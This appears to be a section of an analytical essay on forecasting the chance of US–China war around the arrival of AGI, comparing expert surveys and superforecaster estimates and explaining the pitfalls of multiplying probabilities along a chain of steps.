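*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke et al., 2026) reports a survey of 447 experts that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran in November and December 2025. More than 40% expected a world war (a conflict among great powers on several fronts) within ten years. Seventy per cent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force in that time, up from 50% two years earlier.

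These figures are the share of respondents who expect a world war, not the probability of one. Suppose 40% of respondents think a world war has a 60% chance of happening, and everyone else thinks it has a 10% chance. If people answer yes whenever they consider the war more likely than not, 40% will say yes, but the average probability is only 30%. If everyone put the chance at 45%, nobody would say yes. The trend over time is more informative, if similar people answer each year. About half the respondents were American, and roughly three quarters were over 50.

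The Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong is less pessimistic. In *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, Yan (2026) predicts intense competition over cyberspace and AI but a lower risk of direct war. He counts 82.3% of his previous set of predictions, which covered the decade to 2023, as accurate.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) gave probabilities and argued over their reasons. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median nuclear specialist gave 8%. Both estimates are lower than most of the war forecasts partly because most wars, even between great powers, would kill far fewer people.

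### Estimates tied to AGI

Few people have estimated the probability of conflict over AGI itself. The most specific estimate, by Oscar Delaney and published by IAPS, is a 25% chance that China forces the United States to back down. It is a personal judgement made without a statistical model, and it is not an estimate of the probability of war.

Delaney's figures also imply a 17% chance of a serious confrontation, which combines the 42% chance of a damaging Chinese attack with his 40% chance that the United States would then refuse to back down. Such a confrontation would not necessarily mean war, because the attacks he has in mind start with hacking and covert sabotage. They escalate through assassinations and missile strikes to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across the United States. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before it.

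He adds that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Some of his 25% therefore overlaps with the general forecasts of war, so adding the two would count some events twice.

80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, well above what its adjusted historical rate implies. It discusses AI as one reason for concern, but its estimate is a judgement and does not separate out AI's contribution to the risk. Burdette and Demelash think preventive war is unlikely but do not give a probability.

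### What a dangerous transition would add

An annual risk of 1% implies a 9.6% chance of war over a decade (1 − 0.99^10), which is between the 8% calculated above and the Metaculus forecast.

Now suppose that the approach to AGI takes three of those ten years and changes the annual risk while it lasts.

| Effect of the transition on annual risk | Risk over the three years | Risk over the whole decade |
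|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 1.5% | 8.2% |
| No effect | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Doubles it | 5.9% | 12.3% |
| Triples it | 8.7% | 14.9% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 27.1% | 32.1% |

If the transition triples the annual risk, those three years are nearly as dangerous as an ordinary decade. Nobody knows the actual multiplier, and there is no record to estimate it from because no nuclear power has ever watched a rival approach AGI. The table includes the first row because the multiplier could be below one, for example if fear of losing control of AI led the two governments to reach a working agreement.

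The result also depends on the starting figure. Forecasters who gave a US–China war a 15% chance may already have included the risk from AI. If so, tripling their estimate of annual risk for three years would count that risk twice. The historical rate avoids this problem because it comes almost entirely from years before anyone worried about AGI. However, it is less specific to the United States and China.

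### Multiplying the steps

Another approach is to break the path to war into steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The probabilities here are invented to show the method.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A government sees that its rival is close to AGI | 50% | 50% |
| Its leaders believe that coming second would be a disaster | 40% | 20% |
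| An open attack looks workable | 30% | 6% |
| They order it | 20% | 1.2% |
| It escalates to general war | 25% | 0.3% |

The result is very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. If every step is 1.5 times as likely (75% instead of 50%, for example), the final figure rises from 0.3% to 2.3%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to war gives too low an answer when the steps have a common cause and the estimates ignore it. Suppose there are four steps, each with a 50% chance on average. If they are independent, the chance of all four is about 6%. But suppose the country is equally likely to have reckless leaders, who make each step 90% likely, or cautious ones, who make each step 10% likely. Each step still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance of all four is about 33%. A chain like this also describes only one route to war, so it leaves out sabotage that gets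 out of hand, an attack by the country that already has AGI, and second attempts after a first attack fails.

The method can also overestimate the probability. People rarely assign 1% to a step in a story they find plausible, so 20% may feel like a cautious estimate for ordering an attack on a nuclear power, although no government has ever bombed a nuclear-armed rival to stop a shift in power. The chain may omit points at which leaders could stop, such as talks or a warning from their generals. Some steps also make others less likely. A rival whose AI is advanced enough to alarm its neighbours may also be good at protecting its data centres, which would make an attack seem less likely to work when leaders most wanted one.

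Splitting the problem into steps still helps show where people disagree. Fearon and Aschenbrenner would differ most over the second step, because they disagree about whether AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence. The RAND critics of MAIM would give the third step a low probability.

### Forecasts of attacks on AI facilities

Forecasts of war are a poor substitute for forecasts of preventive attacks on AI. They would not count successful sabotage that led to no fighting, which is the more likely kind of attack. They would also count wars unrelated to AI, such as one that followed a Taiwanese declaration of independence.

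Forecasting questions about attacks on AI facilities are much rarer, and hard to write well. "Will a state attack a data centre?" is too broad, because Iran already did so in March 2026 without trying to slow anyone's AI research. A better question would ask whether the United States or China will deliberately delay the other's frontier AI effort by at least a month before 2030. Even that question could be hard to resolve, because governments don't always admit to attacks. Israel took 11 years to admit bombing Syria's reactor, and no government has officially admitted to Stuxnet. A forecaster who correctly predicted a covert attack on a training run might therefore be scored as wrong.
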